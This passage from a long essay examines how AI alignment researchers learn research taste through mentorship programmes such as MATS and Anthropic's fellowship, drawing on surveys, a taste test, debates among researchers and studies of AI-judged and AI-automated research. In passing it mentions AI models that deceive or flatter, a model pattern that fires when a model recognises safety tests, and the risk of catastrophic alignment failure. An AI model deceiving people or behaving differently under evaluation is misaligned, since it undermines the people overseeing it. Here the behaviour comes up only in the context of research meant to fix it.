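A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks gets 12 hours with them, or 2.5% of the fellow's working time. A year's extension at the same rate would add about 50 hours. The prizewinners whom Dörfler and Eden interviewed thought a student needed about six years with a master. The comparison is a little unfair, because fellows also message their mentors between meetings, usually see a research manager every week and share an office with other fellows. Krebs thought students learned as much from each other as from their professors.

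The last column of the table matters more for taste. When mentors set the direction, a fellow gets much practice at designing experiments and judging results but little at choosing problems. Anthropic's fellows choose their problems from a list that experienced researchers have already filtered, so they learn what good proposals look like but don't see the ideas the mentors rejected.

Anthropic also runs a fellowship, which began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part, according to Anthropic. Mentors again pitch ideas, and fellows choose from them and help shape them. Anthropic promises "close mentorship" but does not commit to a minimum number of hours.

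### Trainees who became mentors

Joint papers don't reliably show who trained whom, because peers also write papers together. For a few mentorship chains, the researchers or their funders have provided better evidence.

One chain begins with Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability at Anthropic. After Cambridge, Nanda did several internships, including one with Filan, and then worked with Olah at Anthropic (Filan, 2023). In July 2023 a funder of AI safety research awarded Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of work with Nanda, according to ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy*. Conmy later joined Nanda's team at DeepMind. He has since moved to Anthropic and now mentors MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

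The link from Olah to Nanda is less certain than the link from Nanda to Conmy. Filan said only that Nanda worked with Olah, which would satisfy Zuckerman's broad definition of an apprentice but perhaps not a stricter one. The link from Nanda to Conmy is clear because Nanda names Conmy as one of his scholars in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. But he adds that Conmy already had several excellent papers when he arrived, and that earlier work also impressed the funder. According to Nanda, Conmy says he still gained a fair amount from the mentoring. Conmy's success is weak evidence of a training effect, since he was already a good researcher.

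In another, faster chain, Alex Cloud was a MATS fellow under Alex Turner in summer 2024 and became Turner's co-mentor when the next cohort started that winter. In a testimonial that Turner and Cloud published, Alex Infanger, a fellow in that cohort, credits Cloud with teaching him to design and run experiments, write well and attempt ambitious research.

Cloud became a mentor after a single summer, but he was already an experienced researcher. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, he had a doctorate in statistics, under Eric Laber at North Carolina State University, and had done applied research at Amazon and the games company Riot. He probably arrived with good standards of evidence and mainly had to learn which alignment problems were worth attempting.

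Stephen McAleer, another of the 11 Anthropic mentors, trained in a more traditional way. By his own account, he did his doctorate with Pierre Baldi at the University of California, Irvine, then postdoctoral research with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon. He worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Most of his apprenticeship took place outside the alignment programmes.

These cases show that people move from trainee to mentor in alignment, sometimes within months, but not how often this happens. MATS advertises figures for papers, jobs and new organisations, but not for fellows who became mentors.

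### What the mentors try to teach

In its report on the summer 2023 programme, MATS said it looks for and tries to develop three things in fellows: depth in one speciality, breadth across the field, and taste, meaning good judgment about research. Nanda says he aims to teach people to do great interpretability research.

Conmy wants fellows who can carry out projects quickly, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach fast execution from scratch. Krebs thought that students could learn technique from many teachers but needed a distinguished one to learn how to use it. The two views may be compatible, because steering a project isn't the same as teaching the fellow to steer. A mentor who makes every important decision can produce a good paper in 12 weeks without changing the fellow's taste much.

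Olah's view is closer to Krebs's. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he separates taste from technique, which in machine learning includes training models and programming well, and says taste is probably harder to develop.

Turner and Cloud's former fellows mostly describe gains in judgment and confidence. Lisa Thiergart recalls that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously. Bruce Lee learned "how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain", and Ariana Azarbal learned to form her own opinions about alignment and test them. Infanger thought he had grown most in judging how research might do some good. Zuckerman's laureates might have said much the same. But these testimonials come from a recruitment page, and fellows who learned nothing would be unlikely to appear there.

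Descriptions of how much time the mentors give also differ slightly. MATS lists more than two hours a week of one-to-one meetings for this team. In *Team Shard alignment mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex*, Turner and Cloud offered about 45 minutes with each of them, and a later version of their page changes Cloud's time to "sporadic meetings".

### Olah's exercises

The basic obstacle to learning taste, according to Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), is that a proper test of an idea often takes months. A researcher therefore learns only a few times a year whether a choice was good. Olah's solution is to collect worse feedback much more often, and he suggests five ways to do it:

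1. Write down a list of research ideas and ask a mentor you respect to rate each from 1 to 10. Think about the ratings you disagree with, then discuss them.
2. When somebody else carries out an idea you once had, compare the result with what you expected.
3. Ask the researchers around you how they choose problems and how their work fits together.
4. Read the history of science, and ask why some people pursued important directions that others ignored.
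5. Look for mistakes in your own taste and your group's. Find a neighbouring school of research that disagrees with yours and state its case as strongly as you can.

Comparing your ideas with other people's results is especially valuable because it tests the ideas against an experiment, rather than another opinion, without your having to run one. Olah admits that seeing someone else publish your idea can be uncomfortable. He does not mention that people publish ideas that worked more readily than ideas that failed, so someone who checks only published papers will probably overrate their own taste.

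One of the best suggestions Olah received from other researchers is very quick to try. Rachel Prudden recommends imagining that another group has just published the paper you have in mind and asking whether you would be excited to read it.

Olah also warns that a student whose interests differ from an adviser's may reshape every idea to suit the adviser. This produces compromises and gives the student little practice at judging what is good. He advises such students to move to a group that shares their interests, or to adopt the group's interests for a while and exercise good taste within them. A 12-week fellow can realistically do only the second.

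### Predicting the mentor

Nanda uses "research taste" more broadly than Olah. For him, it covers every project decision without an obvious right answer, such as whether a strange result deserves a week's investigation or whether an experiment would rule out the alternatives. The term therefore includes much of what scientists would call standards of work.

He compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with examples. A researcher's own projects supply examples slowly. A mentor supplies them faster, because each answer works like a label on an example, marking one choice as good and another as poor. The trainee should get as much as possible out of each answer:

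1. Before asking the mentor which experiment to run, predict both the answer and the reasons.
2. If the answer is different, find out what the mentor knew or considered that you did not.
3. Repeat the mentor's argument in your own words and ask what you have missed.
4. Write down what you expect the experiment to show. Afterwards, ask whether it succeeded or failed because of luck, execution or judgment.
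5. Do the same with papers, guessing the methods and results before you read them.

Suppose a fellow finds that a model tells fewer lies after a certain kind of training, and wants to repeat the experiment on three larger models. She predicts that her mentor will agree, because more models would make the evidence stronger. The mentor asks to read 20 of the model's answers first. Most of them are refusals, so the model is telling fewer lies because it answers fewer questions, not because it has become more honest.

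Her written prediction shows that she would not have thought of this herself. She has also learned the more general lesson of looking at the raw answers before paying for a bigger experiment.

Reading the 20 answers takes an hour. Nanda recommends that beginners focus on skills that give feedback this quickly, such as coding, running experiments and interpreting graphs, and rely on mentors to choose problems for them at first. They should also prefer projects that give partial results early over ambitious ones that produce no results for a year.

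He is wary of confidence because he thinks most researchers acquire it long before their intuitions deserve it. Confidence is useful because it keeps people working through setbacks. But several of his mentees arrived much too attached to flawed ideas, and watching some of those ideas fail helped them.

### Weeks or years?

Olah and Nanda both think people can learn taste deliberately, but that slow feedback makes this hard. Olah thinks exercises like his have improved his own taste and occasionally helped people he mentored, though he says he is "hardly an expert". Nanda expects people to improve fairly quickly at tactical judgment but much more slowly at choosing problems, since it can take months or years to learn whether a choice was right.

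On that view, a short programme can teach much of the judgment needed for experiments but only begin to teach taste in problems. A fellow who had ten ideas rated every week would collect 120 ratings in 12 weeks but probably finish one project. The ratings would be a good guide to what the mentor likes, but one project would be little evidence of whether the mentor is right.

MATS is launching a Residency of 6 to 24 months because, it says, some of the field's basic problems often require years of sustained work. That reason isn't about training, but a resident will see many more of their own choices succeed or fail than a summer fellow does.

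Nanda's experience offers some support for faster learning. Five of his eight scholars in one 2025 cohort had done hardly any interpretability before, and he thought they were doing fantastically by the middle of the programme. However, he supervised their projects and had picked them from many applicants.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to listen to mentors at all. Among the replies that Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his errors came from listening to mentors he respected, while his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers, and noted that this could apply to his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are seldom asked to give advice. He also suspected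 that many doctoral students would struggle if they had to set their own direction from the start.

*Two rules for good research taste*, an essay by agarriga, raises a similar difficulty. It describes taste as a scientist's own rules of thumb for choosing problems and papers, and calls it "deeply personal". If taste varies that much between good researchers, a low rating from one mentor may mean only that the idea would suit another mentor better. A fellow could check this by showing the same list of ideas to two mentors who do not work together.

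### MATS's test of taste

For summer 2026, many MATS mentors asked applicants to take a test of research taste, in which they assessed an imaginary research project involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' later decisions.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share whom at least one mentor or team ranked |
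|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Nearly met expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test modestly predicted the mentors' choices. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one has the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS's combined score for research experience, technical skill and soft skills did about as well (62%). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that a strong CV does not show.

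The test may still not measure taste. Some mentors apparently saw the scores before ranking applicants. If so, the scores predicted the rankings partly because they influenced them. Applicants flagged for misusing AI also scored about as well on average as the top group, so a high score does not prove good judgment. The mentors' rankings are themselves forecasts, made before the applicants had done any of the work.

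Mentors also rate MATS fellows after working with them, though this cohort's ratings are not yet available. In three earlier cohorts, all the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had essentially no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Perhaps everyone admitted could already code well enough, so other abilities made the difference.

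Mentors rated fellows on several qualities separately, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. Fellows whom their mentors liked tended to score well on everything. These ratings therefore cannot show whether fellows improved in taste or technique, or whether their mentors only came to like them more.

### Jobs and papers

The fellowships collect almost all the data on what happens to their own trainees.

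| Source | Group | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% worked on alignment |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 fellows | 75% published in some form; 61% worked full-time on AI safety within five months |
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% work in AI safety or security; 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up |
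| Anthropic, 2026 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published; over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey were only 46% of alumni, which implies a total of about 157. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the share of all alumni doing so would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The share is probably closer to 90%, since a later figure for a much larger group is 75%, but MATS does not explain in its announcement how it calculated that figure.

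MATS reported that three alumni of those early programmes were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. It also reported that, among the fellows who took the spring 2024 extension, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 17% had not found work by December, and only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations.

When advertising its fellowship cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. Its newer figure is over 65%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the training got worse. The programme has grown quickly, recent fellows have had little time to publish, and "produced papers" may include drafts that never came out.

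None of these figures includes a comparison between fellows and similar applicants who were rejected. Someone who beats 17 other applicants to a place would often have found a job in the field without it. If, hypothetically, 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed out also went into AI safety, a rate of 75% among fellows would mean that the programme had changed the careers of about 15 in every 100 fellows. MATS could find the real number by following those of the roughly 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list who never got a place. This would be cheap and much more informative than another survey of alumni.

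A comparison of jobs would still not isolate judgment, since a fellowship also provides contacts and a line on a CV. In late 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni and asked what they credited for its effect on them:

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
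| Other | 6 |

According to this survey's written summary, connections and CVs mattered most, and alumni named skills less often. But alumni named skills more often than any other single item. The summary is right only if the CV, connections and reference items are combined, for a total of 75 mentions. Either way, patronage and reputation seem to be a large part of what alumni think they gained. The survey did not separate taste from coding.

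The same analysis also gives job figures by cohort, but these are best ignored because it seems to misclassify employers. It lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% of the same people as working at AI safety organisations.

The available data on individual mentors consists only of totals. Nanda reported in 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. According to Wiblin, seven of the 50 were at major AI companies by then. Other mentors have published too few comparable figures to tell whether Nanda's trainees do unusually well, and their success may partly reflect the strong applicants he attracts.

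### Too few mentors

MATS has had trouble finding enough mentors, though no longer simply because of a lack of people. About 86 researchers applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25, judging by the breakdown MATS published. MATS accepted 77 fellows, and had hoped to take on more fellows and mentors than it did. Cloud went from fellow to co-mentor in the same intake.

Since then, applications have risen from 878 for that cohort to about 2,200 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, while places have risen from 77 to 120. The number of applicants per place therefore rose from about 11 to 18. Some applicants would not have become good researchers with any mentor, so the ratio overstates how many people the shortage of places is holding back.

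The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. In winter 2023–24 there were 20 mentors for 63 fellows, according to MATS, or about three fellows each. By summer 2026 there were 100 mentors for 120 fellows. This ratio overstates how much attention each fellow gets, because several mentors often share a project, most have full-time research jobs, and a few take many more fellows than the rest. Conmy interviews people from Nanda's selection round because Nanda cannot work with everyone worth interviewing.

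MATS employs research managers to save mentors time by tracking projects and helping fellows when they get stuck. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor thought this had saved them four hours. Mentors estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18% during the programme, which suggests that many of them were still learning to mentor.

Promoting recent trainees is the quickest way to get more mentors. It works well for teaching technique, and someone who struggled with a method last year may explain it better than an expert. It is less clear that it works for teaching taste, because a mentor who was a fellow six months ago has seen the results of very few of their own choices of problem.

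## Whether the Nobel evidence applies to alignment research

Programmes that promise to develop taste in alignment researchers rely on an analogy with the great scientific laboratories. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good alignment research depends on judgment that is partly tacit.
2. People learn such judgment by working closely with those who have it.
3. Today's alignment mentors have it.
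4. The field should therefore spread judgment by expanding its mentoring lineages.

The evidence from laureates is relevant only to the first two premises. The third premise is about particular people working now, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

### Is the judgment tacit, and does it spread?

Alignment researchers use judgment that they have not written down, though some of it is easy to explain. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety experiments, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

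Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair only 53% of the time. Recordings of the discussions show that about 37% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, or because the text was unclear. A sentence or two can clear up a misreading. Another 44% came from what people usually mean by differences in taste: they had different expectations about what would work, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

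Published papers also reveal some of this judgment. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026) hid everything in four safety papers except the main finding and asked seven AI models to guess the remaining experiments. With up to 64 guesses each, the models together found all eight hidden results of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Five of those seven concerned a single technique, so the models may have missed that team's particular interest more than its good judgment. Four papers are too few to settle much, but the first premise seems right as long as it keeps the word "partly".

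The second premise has decent support outside alignment, from the evidence on German mathematics students who lost their professors and Japanese physics students who changed advisers. The TASTE data are a small reason not to assume that contact is enough, though they come from an hour of conversation between near-equals rather than an apprenticeship. Across all judgments, agreement with the other pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

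Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic about teaching. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he thinks the essential skill is noticing fatal difficulties without anyone pointing them out, and admits, "I do not know how to train it into others". One person's failure to train a successor is weak evidence that nobody can, but it is a concern for a field that wants to grow by mentoring.

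### Mentors whose judgment nobody has confirmed

By the time Krebs described what he had learned from Warburg, other biochemists had been building on Warburg's results for decades. A student who doubted Warburg's standards could look at the results those standards had produced. Alignment mentors have papers, citations and the respect of colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that any of their methods will keep an AI system safe once it is far more capable than the people checking it.

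Yudkowsky argues that the alignment field cannot tell real progress from work that only looks like it. In most fields, he writes, optimistic newcomers attack a hard problem, fail, and become "cynical old veterans" who can warn the next generation. He expects the first major failure of alignment to kill everyone, leaving no veterans. He also doubts that brilliant people from fields with quick feedback will do equally good work without it. If he is right about that, the doctorates in statistics or neuroscience that several current mentors have are only limited evidence of good judgment about alignment.

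Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Developers may have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but they can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. For example, researchers can already build toy versions of alignment failures and try to fix them. If Christiano is right, alignment can have veterans, because researchers can gain experience from failures small enough to survive.

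However, Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to solve it until it is too late. This matters more for mentoring, as does his expectation that researchers will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. The two men disagree about a great deal, but both think the biggest judgments may not be corrected in time.

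Senior researchers also disagree about which problems are important. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, complains that most researchers are "streetlighting", or working on problems that are easy instead of problems that matter. He imagines two researchers. Alice spends months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes she has made no progress and moves to another field. Bob spends months on having AI systems debate each other, produces some small results and feels he is making progress. Wentworth thinks Alice has the better judgment. A commenter replied that the theoretical objections to both ideas are much too weak to justify giving up, and that people often abandon a method at the first obstacle. A fellow mentored by Wentworth would learn that Alice was right to move on, while one mentored by this commenter would learn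 that she gave up too soon.

Another commenter pointed out that theorists' lists of the core problems all differ, so most of the theorists must be wrong about something. The same person suggested checking how many of the leading alignment researchers' agendas from 2018 had since made little progress. This is a rough test of taste, but it uses results. It also suggests that persisting with a doomed theory may have harmed the field as much as streetlighting.

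Forecasts might offer a better record, since AI has advanced enough to test some of them. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, commenters were still arguing over whose forecasts had held up. One thought Christiano was ahead of Yudkowsky but not by much, while another said that deferring to Yudkowsky's writings would have led to bad predictions. Even if one forecaster had clearly done better, that would only show a talent for predicting how AI develops, which may well be different from a talent for choosing good research problems.

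Agreement between mentors cannot replace results, because people who are usually wrong can agree as often as people who are usually right. Suppose that one of two proposals is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Baig and colleagues found 68% agreement among confident researchers, which is what this formula gives when *p* is either 80% or 20%. If the two researchers learned from the same mentor, shared mistakes will make them agree more often still.

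The 53% figure may exaggerate the disagreement among experts. An AI model wrote all the proposals and filtered out the weaker ones, so the rest were probably similar in quality. When the confident researchers saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, others agreed with them about 80% of the time. The ten researchers were also not the field's most senior people, though several had as much experience as some current mentors.

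### How soon a check arrives

The best reply to the worry about mentors starts from the fact that much alignment research gets tested quickly. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is valid. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it.

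The table applies these categories to alignment:

| Kind of work | Example | What a check can settle, and how soon | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Training a small model to deceive less | Whether benchmark scores improve, within hours | Whether the benchmarks measure what matters |
| Experimental science | Working out what part of a network does | Whether the explanation predicts new results, within days or months | Whether it holds for far more capable systems |
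| Mathematics | Proving a theorem about an idealized agent | Whether the proof is valid, often within weeks | Whether real AI systems resemble the agent |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a future system is safe | Very little before somebody deploys the system | Almost everything |

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Mentors who do this work have had many chances to discover their mistakes. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter objected that normal science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals and found very different figures, which are not useful until someone works out what each experiment measured.

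The same difficulty appears throughout the last column of the table. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment has unusually many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or deliberately misaligned small models, and then judge how much the results mean for the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among these hard-to-check tasks. Mentors want to teach this task most, but it is one of those where experience corrects their judgment least.

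### An experiment and a theory

Two fellows in the same programme might have very different chances of finding out whether their mentors are right. Suppose the first has found a pattern in a model's activity that seems to appear whenever it recognizes a safety test. Her mentor suspects that the pattern only tracks the word "evaluation". She writes 200 test prompts without the word and 200 ordinary prompts with it. By the next afternoon, she knows that the pattern appeared for 12 of the test prompts and 183 of the ordinary ones.

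The mentor was right, and both can see it. After 30 such predictions over the summer, she will have a fair idea of how often to trust the mentor's suspicions, and she will probably have started to have similar ones herself.

The second fellow wants to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down. His mentor advises against it because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the problem, tried for years and failed. Yudkowsky takes this failure as a sign that the whole approach is probably unworkable. Christiano considers it weak evidence, since the institute was small and could not have solved most problems that established fields solve routinely.

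If the fellow ignores the advice and proves a theorem, a mathematician can check the proof in a week, but nobody can check whether the agent in the theorem resembles the systems that companies will build in ten years, or whether those systems will make the theorem irrelevant. The programme will end long before the fellow or the mentor learns whether the advice was good.

The first fellow still has this problem, though. Her mentor also decided, years ago, that studying the insides of models would help make later ones safe, and thirty correct predictions about experiments do not show that this decision was right. One commenter on Wentworth's essay compared interpretability to GPT-2, an early language model that many academics disliked when nobody could tell whether it was a step towards general AI or an amusement. Many established researchers guessed wrong about it.

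The third premise is therefore reasonable for standards of work and for small choices within an experimental project, where many mentors have a record that a fellow can inspect. For the choice of what to work on, a fellow has to accept the premise mostly without such evidence. Zuckerman's laureates said they had learned both standards and the choice of problems from their masters, whose prizes were evidence that they were good at both.

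### Short programmes, few mentors and shared employers

A programme of ten or twelve weeks may be too short to teach much taste, and it rewards problems that yield a result in that time. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a commenter called Tsvi told a physics doctoral student that MATS would push newcomers towards streetlighting, and that the social pressure would continue afterwards.

A defender of MATS replied that good mentors and critical peers are enormously valuable to a beginner. Others noted that a fellow can learn how the field works and then drop the project. The defender agreed with Tsvi that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have funding for one or two years without six-month deadlines. The problem is probably fixable, since a critic and a defender want the same remedy, and MATS's planned longer residency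 would partly provide it.

The small number of mentors is harder to fix. Suppose each mentor has a 30% chance of favouring an unproductive research direction. If one mentor trains 50 people, there is a 30% chance that all 50 start in an unproductive direction. If ten mentors with independent views train five each, the expected number of misdirected people is still 15, but the chance that all 50 are misdirected is less than one in 100,000. This difference matters a lot when nobody knows which mentors are right. It disappears if all ten mentors learned their taste from the same person, which can happen even in a large lineage.

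*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* claims that the most important problems tend to be hard to explain and so attract less funding and mentorship. Some problems may never attract a mentor, and a mentor can recruit only for problems that both a newcomer and a funder can understand.

The best reply to concerns about alignment's reliance on a few mentors is that a few masters also trained a large share of the physics laureates, and physics did very well. But Rutherford's students could learn from experiments when he was wrong. The Italian geometers relied on a few teachers too, and without prompt correction they went on trusting bad proofs. Some alignment experiments offer the kind of correction physics had, but much alignment theory resembles late Italian geometry. The growing number of mentors also helps, provided they do not all come through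 the same few programmes.

Many mentors share an employer as well. The model that wrote the TASTE proposals worked from 93 projects pitched to Anthropic's fellows, all by researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research or the British government's AI Security Institute. Employees of an AI company may find it easier to see problems that the company can fix than reasons not to build the product. A commenter on Wentworth's essay thought the incentives around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a major funder, were about as serious a problem as streetlighting.

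Companies can answer that their staff work with the newest models and so get the quickest feedback. Working in the same circles also does not seem to make people think alike. The ten TASTE researchers all came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and barely agreed on anything at first. Bowkis and colleagues work at the British institute that supplied some of those projects, yet they published a long critique of automating alignment research, which Anthropic is trying to do. But disagreeing over proposals risks little, and it would be more reassuring if mentors at a company regularly recommended research that could delay its next model.

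### AI systems as judges of ideas

If good mentors are scarce, an AI system might rate a beginner's ideas instead. How useful its ratings are depends mainly on what it learned to predict.

Some systems learn from the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would work better, and let it search earlier papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, clearly beating 25 human experts, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models with 8 billion parameters outperformed some leading models after training on such comparisons.

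Other systems learn from citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained one model to judge which ideas would have more impact, then used it to train a second model to propose such ideas. The judge also worked on later papers, on unfamiliar fields, and on papers matched by author, institution and topic. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a similar method but called citations a "noisy" measure. The noise is a serious problem in alignment because citations show which problems are popular, and Wentworth and his critics disagree about whether the popular problems are the important ones.

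Models do worse when they have to match a research community's choices. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with what researchers went on to publish. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take but poor at finding the concrete approaches. Mentors spend much of their weekly meetings on roughly the second task.

TASTE is the closest test of whether AI can judge alignment research. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference, and other researchers shared it 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models' predictions shifted by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some of them, but they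 often just learned which techniques particular researchers liked, a mistake students can also make with their mentors.

Olah recommends a mentor's rating as a quick proxy for months of testing. A better AI judge could rate 100 of a fellow's ideas in a morning, but if it were trained on mentors' preferences, it would inherit their mistakes. If every fellow consulted the same model, the whole field would in effect have one mentor. Bowkis and colleagues see this danger in research agents that share weights and training data.

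### What beginners lose when AI does the experiments

AI systems can already do some alignment research without a mentor's ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, an agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, got a score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

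For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

This doesn't show that the agents have better taste, because they tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure and learned from every score, while the researchers got one attempt and no feedback. Chen and colleagues argue from the result that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should refine what the agents find. In work that aims to raise a benchmark score, a mentor's sense of which method will succeed may soon matter little. Choosing the benchmark and deciding what a good score means would still take judgment.

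Beginners have traditionally worked their way up to such decisions through routine tasks. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher describes a team that spent most of its time running batches of experiments on toy models, then examining the results and wondering what had gone wrong. The researcher expects better AI tools to make such work three to five times as fast as it was a year earlier. But newcomers also learn to recognize a broken experiment by examining disappointing results. The first tasks AI is taking over are the quick-feedback ones that Nanda recommends to beginners.

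Bowkis and colleagues expect people to end up working much like a funding body, reading finished work and deciding what to support. Most people who now do that job well spent years producing their own research. Someone who went straight to it would have to catch kinds of errors they had never made, in work that AI systems had learned to make convincing.

The loss is plausible, but none of these studies measured what beginners learn. AI could also speed up their training. A fellow who would once have finished one project in 12 weeks might finish four, and see four choices of problem succeed or fail. Beginners could learn from the agents' records too, because each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing its score. A beginner could read the 163 papers on deception, more finished experiments than any apprentice of Warburg's had to practise on, and predict each score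 before looking it up.

This kind of practice would teach a beginner which methods raise a score, but not whether the score measures deception. To test whether such practice can replace hands-on work, a programme could have half its fellows run their own experiments for the first month while the other half delegate theirs to AI. It could then give both groups a set of flawed results and count how many flaws each fellow finds.
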